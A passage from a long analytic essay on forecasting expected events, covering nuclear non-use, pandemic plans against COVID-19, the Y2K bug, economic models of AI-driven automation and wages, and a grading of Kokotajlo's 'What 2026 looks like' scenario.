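In June 1945, Franck and colleagues pointed out that the United States had large stocks of poison gas but did not use them, and that polls showed the public opposed using gas even to shorten the war with Japan. They were arguing against dropping the bomb, but the precedent could also have suggested that states might keep a terrible weapon for decades without using it.

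The main reply to Schelling is that the world was lucky. Robert McNamara, who was US defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and later campaigned against relying on nuclear weapons, said in the documentary *The Fog of War* (2003) that luck had prevented nuclear war. By some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty correctly judged it a false alarm.

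The record alone can't settle how much luck was involved. If the chance of a nuclear explosion in war or by accident is the same every year, *p*, then:

$$\text{chance of no explosion in } n \text{ years} = (1-p)^n$$

An annual risk of 0.1% gives a 92% chance of no explosion in the 81 years since Nagasaki, a risk of 1% gives 44%, and a risk of 5% gives about 2%. So the absence of an explosion is good evidence against a risk of 5% a year, but it hardly distinguishes 1% from 0.1%. The difference matters because a risk of 1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of at least one explosion over the next century.

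Schelling wondered whether to call the non-use of nuclear weapons an achievement or "stunning good fortune". Both probably played a part. The convention against using them explains well why leaders who had time to think chose other weapons, but not why a false alarm or a bomber accident didn't end in disaster. Even then, officers who regard nuclear weapons as unthinkable may look harder for a reason not to fire.

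### Whether the warnings helped to prevent what they warned of

Kennedy's forecast may well have helped prevent the spread of nuclear weapons it predicted. He made it to justify negotiating a test ban, and he signed a partial one that year. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In the 1970s, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. Schelling thought that efforts to stop the spread had succeeded more than most authorities expected.

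People often quote Kennedy's prediction as if it were unconditional. Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, replaces the words "unless we are successful" with an ellipsis. The omission makes Kennedy look like a bad forecaster, but the low number of nuclear-armed states is at least consistent with the conditional prediction he made.

But the case for crediting Kennedy's warning has gaps. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, and India, which had signed it, tested its 1974 device underground. France and China refused to sign. China's 1964 test probably alarmed American officials more than anything Kennedy had said. Many of the likely nuclear powers might have decided against the bomb anyway, because of its cost or because an ally already protected them. Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, which gave him a reason to stress the highest numbers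 he could defend. The warning probably helped, but nobody can say how many of the expected nuclear powers would have built the bomb without it.

The Franck committee's warning was more accurate than Kennedy's but had no such effect. It went to a few officials in a secret report, and eight weeks later the United States bombed Hiroshima without warning.

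## The pandemic that governments planned for as influenza

Scientists who warned of a pandemic in the 2000s had more effect than the Franck committee, because governments wrote plans and spent money in response. They most feared H5N1, a bird flu that by November 2005 had infected 121 people in four countries and killed 62 of them, though it did not yet spread easily between people. The Homeland Security Council's *National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza* (2005) set out what the United States would do if it began to. The council expected that if H5N1 did not cause the next pandemic, another influenza virus would. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2005), President George W. Bush requested $7.1 billion in emergency funding to begin the work.

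British officials also expected influenza. The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* ranks a new influenza pandemic among the greatest threats facing the country. Officials wrote it after the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009, and warned that it would be dangerous to assume the next one would be mild too. They thought an adapted version of the plan could be used for outbreaks of other diseases, such as a hospital outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that had spread to many countries in 2003.

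In August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rehearsed a pandemic with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a scenario in which tourists catch a new influenza virus in China and fly home with it, and forecasters expect 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. American deaths from COVID-19 passed 586,000 in May 2021 and later exceeded 1.1 million.

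Another exercise that year, Event 201, used a coronavirus. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held it in New York on 18 October for leaders from business, government and public health. In its scenario, a new coronavirus passes from bats to pigs to people in Brazil, spreads partly through people with mild symptoms, and kills 65 million people in eighteen months, with no vaccine in the first year. About two months after the exercise, doctors in Wuhan began to see patients with an unexplained pneumonia. The organisers later said, fairly, that they had not made a prediction, but they had clearly considered the possibility of a coronavirus pandemic.

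British officials had also considered a new infectious disease like SARS, but had effectively ruled out one that would kill large numbers of people. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from module 1 of the Covid inquiry*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter recalls that the government's 2017 risk register included such diseases, with a "reasonable worst case" of up to 100 deaths. By the end of 2023, more than 230,000 people in the UK had died with COVID-19 on their death certificates, about 2,300 times as many.

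### What the planners took from influenza

British planners' most important assumption was that nobody could stop the virus. People with influenza usually fall ill two or three days after catching it, so each case quickly leads to the next, and health workers have little time to find a patient's contacts. The Department of Health concluded that trying to halt the spread would waste public health resources. It cited modelling in which a 90% cut in air travel to the UK delayed the peak by only one to two weeks, and a 99.9% cut by perhaps two months.

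Officials expected the virus to spread whatever they did, so they planned mainly to treat the sick and keep services running. The United States and Britain stockpiled antiviral drugs that work against influenza and relied on manufacturers' long experience of making a new influenza vaccine each year. British planners expected the first doses of a pandemic vaccine in four to six months, and American planners wanted enough for the whole population within six months.

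The plans also reflected which people influenza might harm most. British officials thought children and otherwise fit younger adults could be at relatively greater risk, because older people might have some immunity from catching a similar virus earlier in life. COVID-19 turned out to be far more dangerous to older people than to the young.

For the economy, the Department of Health offered a deliberately simple illustration. It supposed that half of all employees would fall ill and that each would miss about 3.5% of the working year, in an economy producing £1.6 trillion a year:

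$$0.5 \times 0.035 \times £1{,}600 \text{ billion} = £28 \text{ billion}$$

That is 1.75% of a year's output, but Britain's output fell by about 10% in 2020. The calculation covered people too ill to work, but not the shops, restaurants and theatres that the government closed, or the healthy customers who stayed at home.

The planners did better on the number of deaths. In their worst case, half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those would die, or nearly 790,000 people in a country of 63 million. They thought this combination unlikely and told local authorities to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths, possibly within 15 weeks. The number of COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2023 fell within that range, but they occurred over almost four years, and lockdowns and vaccines kept the number down.

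### How COVID-19 differed

| Feature of COVID-19 | US plan: Homeland Security Council | UK plan: Department of Health |
|---|---|---|
| Spread by people without symptoms | Absent | Mentioned |
| Lockdowns | Mentioned, as limits on gatherings and travel | Absent |
| Vaccine within a year | Planned for, within six months | Planned for, in four to six months |
| School closures | Absent | Planned for locally, mentioned as a wider last resort |
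| Political division | Absent | Absent |
| Economic rebound | Absent | Mentioned, as an aim |

The British planners wrote that some people infected with influenza would have few or no symptoms and might still pass it on. But they mainly advised sick people to stay at home, which does little to stop carriers who feel well from infecting others. COVID-19 spread differently from both influenza and SARS. Tom Solomon, a scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, says that people with COVID-19 could infect others for days before they fell ill, and that many never had symptoms. Health workers therefore needed to test people who felt well and trace their contacts. Martin Hibberd, also quoted there, explains that countries had contained SARS in 2003 because most patients showed symptoms before they could infect anybody.

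British officials had decided in advance not to close borders, stop mass gatherings or control public transport. They valued large crowds as a sign of "normality" that might keep up morale. On 23 March 2020, the government ordered people to stay at home. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, calls the order "hitherto unimaginable". This is an overstatement, since China had locked down Wuhan two months earlier. The mathematician Thomas House also points out that American officials had proposed similar measures under Bush and the Obama administration shelved them. But the American strategy of 2005 asked families to be ready to avoid gatherings and non-essential travel for only "several days or weeks".

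Planners were too optimistic about vaccines. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain gave its first dose outside a trial on 8 December, eleven months later rather than the six planners had assumed. This was still much faster than most experts expected in early 2020, when nobody had ever licensed a vaccine against a human coronavirus. According to Christophe Fraser, an epidemiologist at Oxford, a more serious gap was that the British planners never considered holding back the first wave until a vaccine was ready. They had written that local measures could not be relied on to "buy time", but governments spent most of 2020 doing that.

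British policy was generally to keep schools open once the virus was established, although officials did not rule out wide closures in a very severe pandemic. Schools closed to most pupils on 20 March 2020. The American rehearsal gave a better idea of the trouble closures would cause. HHS found that states in the exercise closed schools at different times, which confused participants, and that the closures had many knock-on effects in communities.

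Neither government planned for people to divide along party lines over masks and vaccines. The British planners worried about public disorder, but they expected shortages and overloaded services to cause it. In the United States, politics affected who died. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) compared deaths among registered voters in Florida and Ohio with the number expected from earlier years. After all adults became eligible for vaccines, the excess death rate was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats.

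The economic rebound was a surprise too. American unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, yet the recession lasted only two months, the shortest on record, and unemployment was below 4% by the end of 2021. Governments had ordered businesses to close and replaced much of the lost income, so many people could go back to work and spend when the rules changed. British planners wanted a return to normality "at the earliest opportunity", but neither plan contained anything like the wage subsidies and payments that helped bring it about.

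### Did the best-prepared countries do better?

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on related factors such as their health systems. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average was 40.2. The index's makers stressed that no country was fully prepared, but the ranking attracted more attention.

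Early in the pandemic, Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores on the index had recorded more cases and deaths. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that its rankings were also a poor guide to how the mostly rich countries of the OECD had fared.

Defenders of the index replied that unprepared countries also record a smaller share of their deaths. Suppose two countries each lose 200 people per 100,000. If one records 90% of its deaths and the other 20%, their official rates are 180 and 40, and the country with the better health service appears to have done far worse. In India, for example, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that there were 4.7 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about ten times the official toll from COVID-19, though the Indian government disputed the estimate. Excess deaths are those above the number expected from earlier years, so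 they include victims who were never tested.

Two larger studies tried to correct for poor reporting and reached different conclusions. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) used estimates of infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusted for differences such as age and income. They found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Trust predicted infections better. They calculated that, if the link was causal, raising every country's level of trust between people to Denmark's might have prevented 40% of infections.

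Ledesma and colleagues (2023) compared preparedness scores with excess deaths in 183 countries in 2020 and 2021, adjusting for age, and found that better-prepared countries did have lower mortality. Some of the researchers had helped create the index and so had a stake in the result, but they used excess deaths, which are a better measure than official tolls. Part of the disagreement between studies may come from adjusting for income. Rich countries tend to score higher, so removing the effect of income may also remove some of the effect of preparedness.

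Even if Ledesma and colleagues are right, the index poorly predicted how its two top-ranked countries would fare. Both count deaths well, and both had many more than normal. New Zealand, ranked 35th, had fewer deaths than normal over those two years. The index could measure a country's laboratories and written plans, but not how early its leaders would act.

### The wrong pandemic

Hallett found that people in Britain and abroad thought in 2019 that the UK was among the best-prepared countries, but that it was "ill prepared" for any catastrophic emergency. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* quotes the finding that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* says the 2011 strategy was outdated and too inflexible to adapt. The government abandoned the strategy early in the pandemic.

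House thinks it makes little sense to criticize governments for preparing for influenza. He argues that officials never meant to treat every influenza pandemic as mild, and that coronaviruses differ so much that a plan for one might not suit another. He also defends the scientists who hesitated in early 2020, because nobody knew whether lockdowns would reduce transmission or do more harm than good.

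He is right that the name of the virus matters less than the phrase suggests. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports a deeper criticism by the inquiry, that officials treated widespread deaths as inevitable and planned to manage them instead of preventing the spread. Fraser thinks the plans were as unfit for influenza as for other viruses. Ministers facing an influenza with a 2.5% fatality rate would have been under the same pressure to close things down, and would have known no more about the harm that would do. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised the government, notes that nobody had worked out the social and economic harm of a lockdown.

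### What was still useful

The influenza drugs in the stockpiles did not work against a coronavirus, and Britain's stock of protective equipment had no gowns. Preparations that depended less on which virus appeared were more useful. In 2011, British officials were commissioning research protocols with ethical approval in advance, so that studies could start as soon as a new virus arrived. Peter Horby of Oxford welcomes the inquiry's call for more of these "hibernated" studies. He helped to lead a large British trial that found by June 2020 that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

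The 2011 planners had also noted that ministers could use the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 to make regulations against a serious threat such as SARS. In March 2020, ministers used that act to enforce a lockdown in England that nobody had planned. The American strategy encouraged employers to prepare for working from home, and Britain's advised them to talk to their telecommunications providers. Much of the earlier work on vaccines was useful too. The Oxford team that made one of the first COVID-19 vaccines had already worked on a vaccine against Middle East respiratory syndrome, which is caused by another coronavirus.

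The American exercise predicted the institutional problems well. HHS found that it had neither the authority nor the money to lead a national response, that states didn't know how to ask for supplies, and that the country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines. It also warned that other countries would buy up scarce equipment if American funding came late. Almost any fast-spreading respiratory virus would have exposed these weaknesses, so a robust plan, meaning one that does acceptably well across many scenarios, would have concentrated on them. The assistant secretary in charge signed the report's covering message on 9 December 2019, which left almost no time to fix anything.

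### Expected events that did not surprise

One objection to arguing from 1914, nuclear weapons and COVID-19 is that people remember these events partly because they were surprising. If 97 of every 100 widely expected events went as forecast, a historian could still write a book about the other three. So these cases can show that expected events sometimes surprise people, and how that happens, but not how often.

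The Year 2000 computer problem is a useful test because people expected it for years and it went much as engineers said it would. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so 1999 was 99 and 2000 would be 00. A program that calculated the age of someone born in 1950 by subtracting 50 from 00 would get minus 50. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about two-digit years in the 1970s, and Peter de Jager's article *Doomsday 2000* (1993) brought the problem to a wide audience of computer professionals.

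Engineers knew what caused the Year 2000 bug, when it would cause failures and how to fix it. They searched old programs, corrected the dates, and tested systems by setting their clocks forward. The research firm Gartner estimated that the work would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. When the date came, the failures were mostly small and of the expected kind. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

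The more dramatic forecasts failed. The economist Edward Yardeni gave a 70% chance of a severe worldwide recession in 2000, and none came, which gives him a Brier score of 0.49. Warnings like his may have helped to get the computers repaired, but countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had little trouble. Those countries may have depended less on old software or used foreign products that others had already fixed, but engineers probably also overestimated the danger.

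People can expect an event for years and also get its details largely right, as they did with the Year 2000 computer problem. The faults were already in their computers, and they could see what would break by changing a clock. They can't run the same test on a virus that has not emerged or an AI system that nobody has built.

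## The economy after the transition, derived from economic theory

An economist can study how an economy would cope with machines that do people's work by assuming that a particular technology has arrived and working out what ordinary theory implies. Robin Hanson did this at book length in *The Age of Em* (2016), probably the fullest attempt to describe a society after such a transition. He had argued against Vinge in 1998 that people can learn a lot about minds more capable than their own.

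### Hanson's ems

Hanson assumes that the next great change comes from brain emulations, which he calls ems. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), he explains that engineers would make an em by scanning a particular human brain, recording the features and connections of its cells, and building a computer model that processes signals in the same way. A good enough model would behave much as the original person would, so it could do the same jobs.

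This assumption lets Hanson apply what economists and other social scientists already know about people, rather than predict minds unlike ours. Engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, and the resulting em would have a human personality. Hanson mostly assumes competitive markets and works out the consequences, down to the dense, hot cities that would house the computers.

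In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson concludes that the wages of ems, which are computer emulations of human brains, would fall close to the cost of running them. Suppose an em accountant does work worth $40 an hour, and its computer and electricity cost $1 an hour. Running another copy would earn $39 an hour, so people would keep making copies until competition pushed the wage barely above $1. Workers in rich countries have escaped this because a new worker takes about twenty years to raise, and parents don't have children whenever it would be profitable. Ems would lack that protection, since copies of a few skilled people who agreed to be copied could fill a whole profession. Ronald Bailey's review of the book in *Reason*, "Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World", describes the typical em's pay as just enough to cover its energy and the rent on its hardware.

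The result depends on unrestricted copying. A government that licensed copies could keep em wages high, much as limits on medical training can keep doctors' pay high, but it would also have to stop employers from moving the work to countries that don't require licences.

Hanson gets the growth rate partly from history. By his account, the world economy grew at a steady pace within each past age, and each change of age made growth more than a hundred times faster within less than one doubling time of the old age. World output now doubles about every 15 years, or 180 months. After another such jump, it would double every month or faster. Two years of monthly doubling would multiply output by 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 17 million. But the pattern is based on only two earlier jumps, to farming and to industry, and nobody measured output during the first.

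His theoretical reason seems stronger. A firm that doubles its machines today soon runs short of people to work with them, so each further machine adds less. If factories can make the workers too, the economy can grow about as fast as its factories can reproduce themselves. A month would also seem much longer to ems, which would run up to a thousand times faster than humans, according to a talk summary of Hanson's *The Age of Em*. At that speed, an em would live through about 83 years in a month.

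Hanson expects ordinary humans to retire and live comfortably on their investments, because they couldn't compete with ems who cost a dollar an hour. If investments grew as fast as the economy, doubling every month, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. Somebody who invested three months late would have an eighth as much, and people who owned nothing would have to rely on relatives, charity or the state. Humans would also need ems to respect the property of people who think far more slowly and no longer work, and economic theory alone can't guarantee that they would.

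### The critics, and the arrival of language models

Hanson reassures his readers that near-subsistence wages have been normal for almost all animals and, until a few hundred years ago, almost all humans, and that they still are for a billion people. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Econlib (2016) that a parent whose child was going to earn such a wage would feel worse on hearing this. Hanson also argues that ems could work most of the time without suffering hunger, pain, sickness or hard physical labour, but Caplan thought he greatly overstated how good an em's life would be.

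In a further exchange on Econlib (2016), the two argued about the philosophy of mind and about how little the book says on biological humans. The second complaint is serious for anyone who reads the book to find out what would happen to people like themselves.

Hanson answered that most of his predictions would hold even if Caplan's main criticisms were right, and challenged him to judge five random pages. In another Econlib post, Caplan says he limited the test to the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and used a random number generator to pick pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336. On page 189, Hanson argues that an em economy would grow faster partly because competition would replace inefficient arrangements more aggressively, and Caplan found this reasonable. Choosing pages at random is a good way to examine a long scenario, since the critic can't pick out the weakest claims.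 But the test can only check whether the claims follow from the assumptions, because there are no events to compare them with.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson says that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who reviewed *The Age of Em*, accepted almost everything in the book about what would happen if cheap ems were the next huge social change. Alexander disagreed about how likely that change was, and Hanson replied that he claimed less expertise on its likelihood. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Hanson quotes in *Age of Em Criticism*, cared less about the book's official topic and valued it as a comment on the present world.

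*The Age of Em* forecasts what the economy would look like if brain emulation came before other forms of transformative AI. That order now looks unlikely, because language models can already do a good deal of paid work and nobody has emulated a human brain.

Part of the wage argument still applies, since it requires only that workers be cheap to copy. A trained language model is software, so its owner can run another copy wherever a computer is available. Competition between suppliers should push the price of the model's work towards the cost of running it, though a company with few rivals could charge far more. The model receives no wage, so the income goes to the owners of models and chips.

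In a later statement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson still expects a transition lasting roughly a decade, some time in the next few centuries, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. He bases this on past trends, without assuming brain emulations (ems).

Most of what he derived from human psychology does not apply to language models, which were never people. He expected ems to form clans of copies of the same person, to adopt religious attitudes like those of farming societies, and to do their best work at a subjective age of 50 or more. His prediction that most ems would be temporary copies, deleted after a short task, still fits, because developers already use AI agents in much this way. In general, though, his vivid details depended on AI arriving through brain emulation, and language models made them obsolete.

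### How well machines replace people

Growth models leave out clans and religions and reduce the economy to a few equations. In a very simple one, output *Y* depends on machine work *K* and human work *L*:

$$Y = \left(0.5K^{\rho} + 0.5L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The number ρ measures how well machines replace people. When ρ is 1, a unit of machine work can take the place of a unit of human work in any job. When ρ is negative, production requires both, as a delivery requires a lorry and a driver. Economists often use the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), instead, so a ρ of −1 is an elasticity of 0.5.

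Suppose human work stays at 1 while machine work rises from 1 to 100. In every case, output starts at 1 and the wage (the extra output per extra unit of human work) starts at 0.5, so workers start with half of all income.

| ρ | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 0 (as a limit) | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 1 | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1% |

If ρ is −1, a hundredfold increase in machine work almost doubles output, and even an infinite increase could not more than double it. Human work is then so scarce that workers receive nearly all the income. If ρ is 1, the same increase raises output about fiftyfold, the wage doesn't change, and the owners of machines receive almost all the income. A forecaster who knew the exact number of machines but not ρ could not tell whether workers would end up with nearly all the income or almost none.

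Growth before the transition would be little help in estimating ρ. If machine work rises by only 10%, output rises to 1.048 times its earlier level when ρ is −1 and to 1.050 times when ρ is 1. In real data, recessions and measurement errors would hide a difference that small.

Income shares are more informative, and economists use them to estimate ρ. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which puts ρ between −1.5 and −1. But that estimate describes past machines, and a transition would consist largely of machines taking on work that past machines couldn't do, which would change ρ.

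### Bottlenecks

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models production as a set of tasks that all have to get done, and automation as machines taking over more of them. The essential tasks that are hard to improve then limit growth, however productive the others become. Farming, for example, became far more productive in the twentieth century, but food also became cheap, so farming shrank as a share of the economy and further gains in it mattered less. In the model, growth could still explode if AI took over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

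Jones and Tonetti call the hard tasks "weak links", and use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. They imagine AI doing half of all paid human work, which is about a third of the economy, infinitely well and at no cost. Output would then rise by less than a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.5 it would rise by half, and with 0.75 it would more than triple. The calculation understates the gain if displaced people can move into the remaining jobs, because it leaves out the extra work they would do there.

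They then simulate the future with two speeds of automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than without any acceleration. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means that growth has gone beyond what the equations can describe.

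For each speed, Jones and Tonetti also model three outcomes. In their baseline, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and workers' share of income stays roughly stable at a little under two-thirds. If machines eventually do everything, the owners of capital receive all the income. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, workers eventually receive all of it. With automation at its historical speed, the paths of income per person look the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so economists could have decades of excellent data and still not know which outcome to expect.

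Their measurements of the past are also uncertain. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years, a method of measurement they call "heroic". By their March 2026 figures, American business would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, had put automation's share of past growth at around half. If the rate of automation ChatGPT estimated is twice the true rate, the minimum amount by which machines' yearly productivity growth exceeds people's falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

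Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take weak links. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because its author expects automation sooner. Past evidence can't easily settle when machines will be able to do things they can't do yet.

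The weak links that slow growth may not delay the dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that machines must take over the vast majority of the links to speed up growth, but someone who wants to cause harm may need to break only one, such as the security of the financial system.

### Wages on the way to full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change as machines take over tasks in order of complexity, until they reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that can do every task a human can. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but also lowers them by pushing people into a shrinking set of tasks. Investment in new machines helps workers as long as some tasks still require people. Whether wages rise or fall therefore depends on how fast investment grows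 relative to automation.

"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" simulates four paths for automation. If machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow at roughly 2% a year indefinitely. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then start growing again around the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make workers scarce by comparison.

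A "collapse" in this model means that a worker earns only what a machine doing the same work would earn. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage falls to about 36% of its original level. Hanson's result for ems is similar, since in both cases employers can get as many equivalent workers as they are willing to pay for.

After full automation, the economy grows at 18% a year. This figure comes from a short formula, in which output per unit of capital is 0.5, impatience is 4%, machines wear out at 10% a year, and the number 2 measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption:

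$$\text{growth} = \frac{0.5 - 0.04 - 0.10}{2} = 0.18$$

If each unit of capital produced 0.3 units of output instead of 0.5, growth would be 8%. Korinek and Suh describe these values as standard in the literature, but that literature is about economies run by people. The deadlines of 5 and 20 years are also inputs, and come from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The prediction that wages fall is more reliable than the numbers, because wages collapse at full automation however much people save.

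Even the direction of wages can change if the model includes something that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh gave a fixed resource 10% of income in their slowest scenario, where wages had previously grown forever, wages peaked after about ten years. They also found that a society could protect wages by reserving enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for humans even when machines could do them. How many jobs a society would reserve is a political question that can't be derived from the equations.

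Korinek and Suh assume a pace of automation. The research group Epoch AI tried to derive it in *GATE* (2025), a model that connects AI development to the rest of the economy. Investment pays for computing power, more computing power and better algorithms allow AI to do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model includes the costs of expanding quickly, so investors can't build everything at once. Anyone can change the settings on a website and see how the results change, which helps show which assumptions matter but not whether they are correct.

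### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents made forecasts about the American economy, first overall and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today, though firms may take longer to adopt it.

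The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, and 3.5% under rapid progress. The AI specialists expected 5.3% under rapid progress. No group's median was close to the 30% that some writers on explosive growth discuss.

Economists expected rapid AI progress to cut workers' share of national income from about 55% in 2025 to 45% by 2050, and the AI specialists expected 40%. The economists' growth forecasts imply that the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 under rapid progress than in their overall forecast. But they expected the median household's income to be only about 7% higher ($100,000 instead of $93,175, after inflation).

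| Forecast | Assumption | Growth | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, as reported by Karger and colleagues | Modest adoption in the near term | About 0.07 percentage points a year added to productivity growth | Workers' share probably falls |
| Jones and Tonetti | Automation follows its historical pattern | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Workers' share roughly stable in the baseline, eventually 100% or zero in the other two endings |
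| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 3.5% a year in the late 2040s | Median household income of $100,000 in 2050 |
| Jones and Tonetti | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 | The same three endings for workers' share |
| Korinek and Suh | Machines can do every task within 5 or 20 years | 18% a year | Wages collapse |
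| *The Age of Em* | Cheap brain emulations | Doubling in under a month | Ems near subsistence, humans living on investments |

These forecasts differ partly because they cover different dates and kinds of AI. Karger and colleagues looked for other sources of disagreement by splitting up the variance, or spread, of economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 79% came from each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario, 16% from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how far AI would progress. If this is right, the economists could agree on what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about growth almost as much as they do now.

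In their written reasons, economists most often mentioned the slow spread of earlier inventions, such as electricity and personal computers. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Their low figures are also consistent with the weak-link models, because even when AI is better at most tasks, some tasks still hold back the rest.

The survey probably leaves out some of the disagreement about AI itself. Two economists who both accepted the rapid scenario could have imagined quite different AI systems, and no scenario covered the much faster progress that some people expect. Of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted, 147 completed the survey. The researchers displayed past growth figures prominently beside the questions, which they acknowledge may have moved the forecasts closer to the historical average.

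## Two year-by-year scenarios, graded against events

Economic models of the transition usually take the pace of automation as given and leave out who does what. Daniel Kokotajlo has twice tried to supply that detail with a scenario forecast that goes through events in order. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo 2021), written before he worked at OpenAI, covers 2022 to 2026, so readers can now check nearly all of it. *AI 2027*, which he and four others published in April 2025, continues to superintelligence, and its boldest claims are about years still to come.

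### One year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 story at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that all of it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and so on. Each year's forecast was therefore conditional on the years before it.

He gave two main reasons for working this way. First, most writers choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events run forwards. Second, most serious discussion of AI's future used abstractions, such as fast or slow takeoff, so people could argue for a long time without learning what the others expected to see. He also warned that he had made up a lot to get the detail he wanted and expected the world to diverge from the story quickly. He wrote that anyone who later held this against him should produce a story from 2021 that was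 as detailed and more accurate.

In *What 2026 looks like*, companies train very large models on text and images in 2022 and turn them into chatbots that are fun but erratic. The hype becomes "insane" in 2023 and fades in 2024. Nobody trains anything much bigger that year, the chip shortage eases, and the United States and China use export controls to fight over chips. In 2025, an AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, as well as human experts. Developers then use the same methods to build AI assistants, which finally work in 2026. By then, AI-made propaganda and censorship have split the internet into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin.

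### The grades for 2022 to 2024

In February 2025, one reader picked out 35 claims from the first three years of the story and graded them:

| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The grader's own totals say 8 partly right and 6 wrong, but the rows add up to 9 and 7.)

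This record is impressive for a story that its author expected to go wrong quickly. The method should also produce a falling share, since mistakes about one year carry over into the next. But there are too few claims to show a decline with much confidence. If the 14 fully right grades for 2022 and 2024 were assigned at random among those years' 25 claims, seven or more would go to the nine claims for 2022 about 11% of the time.

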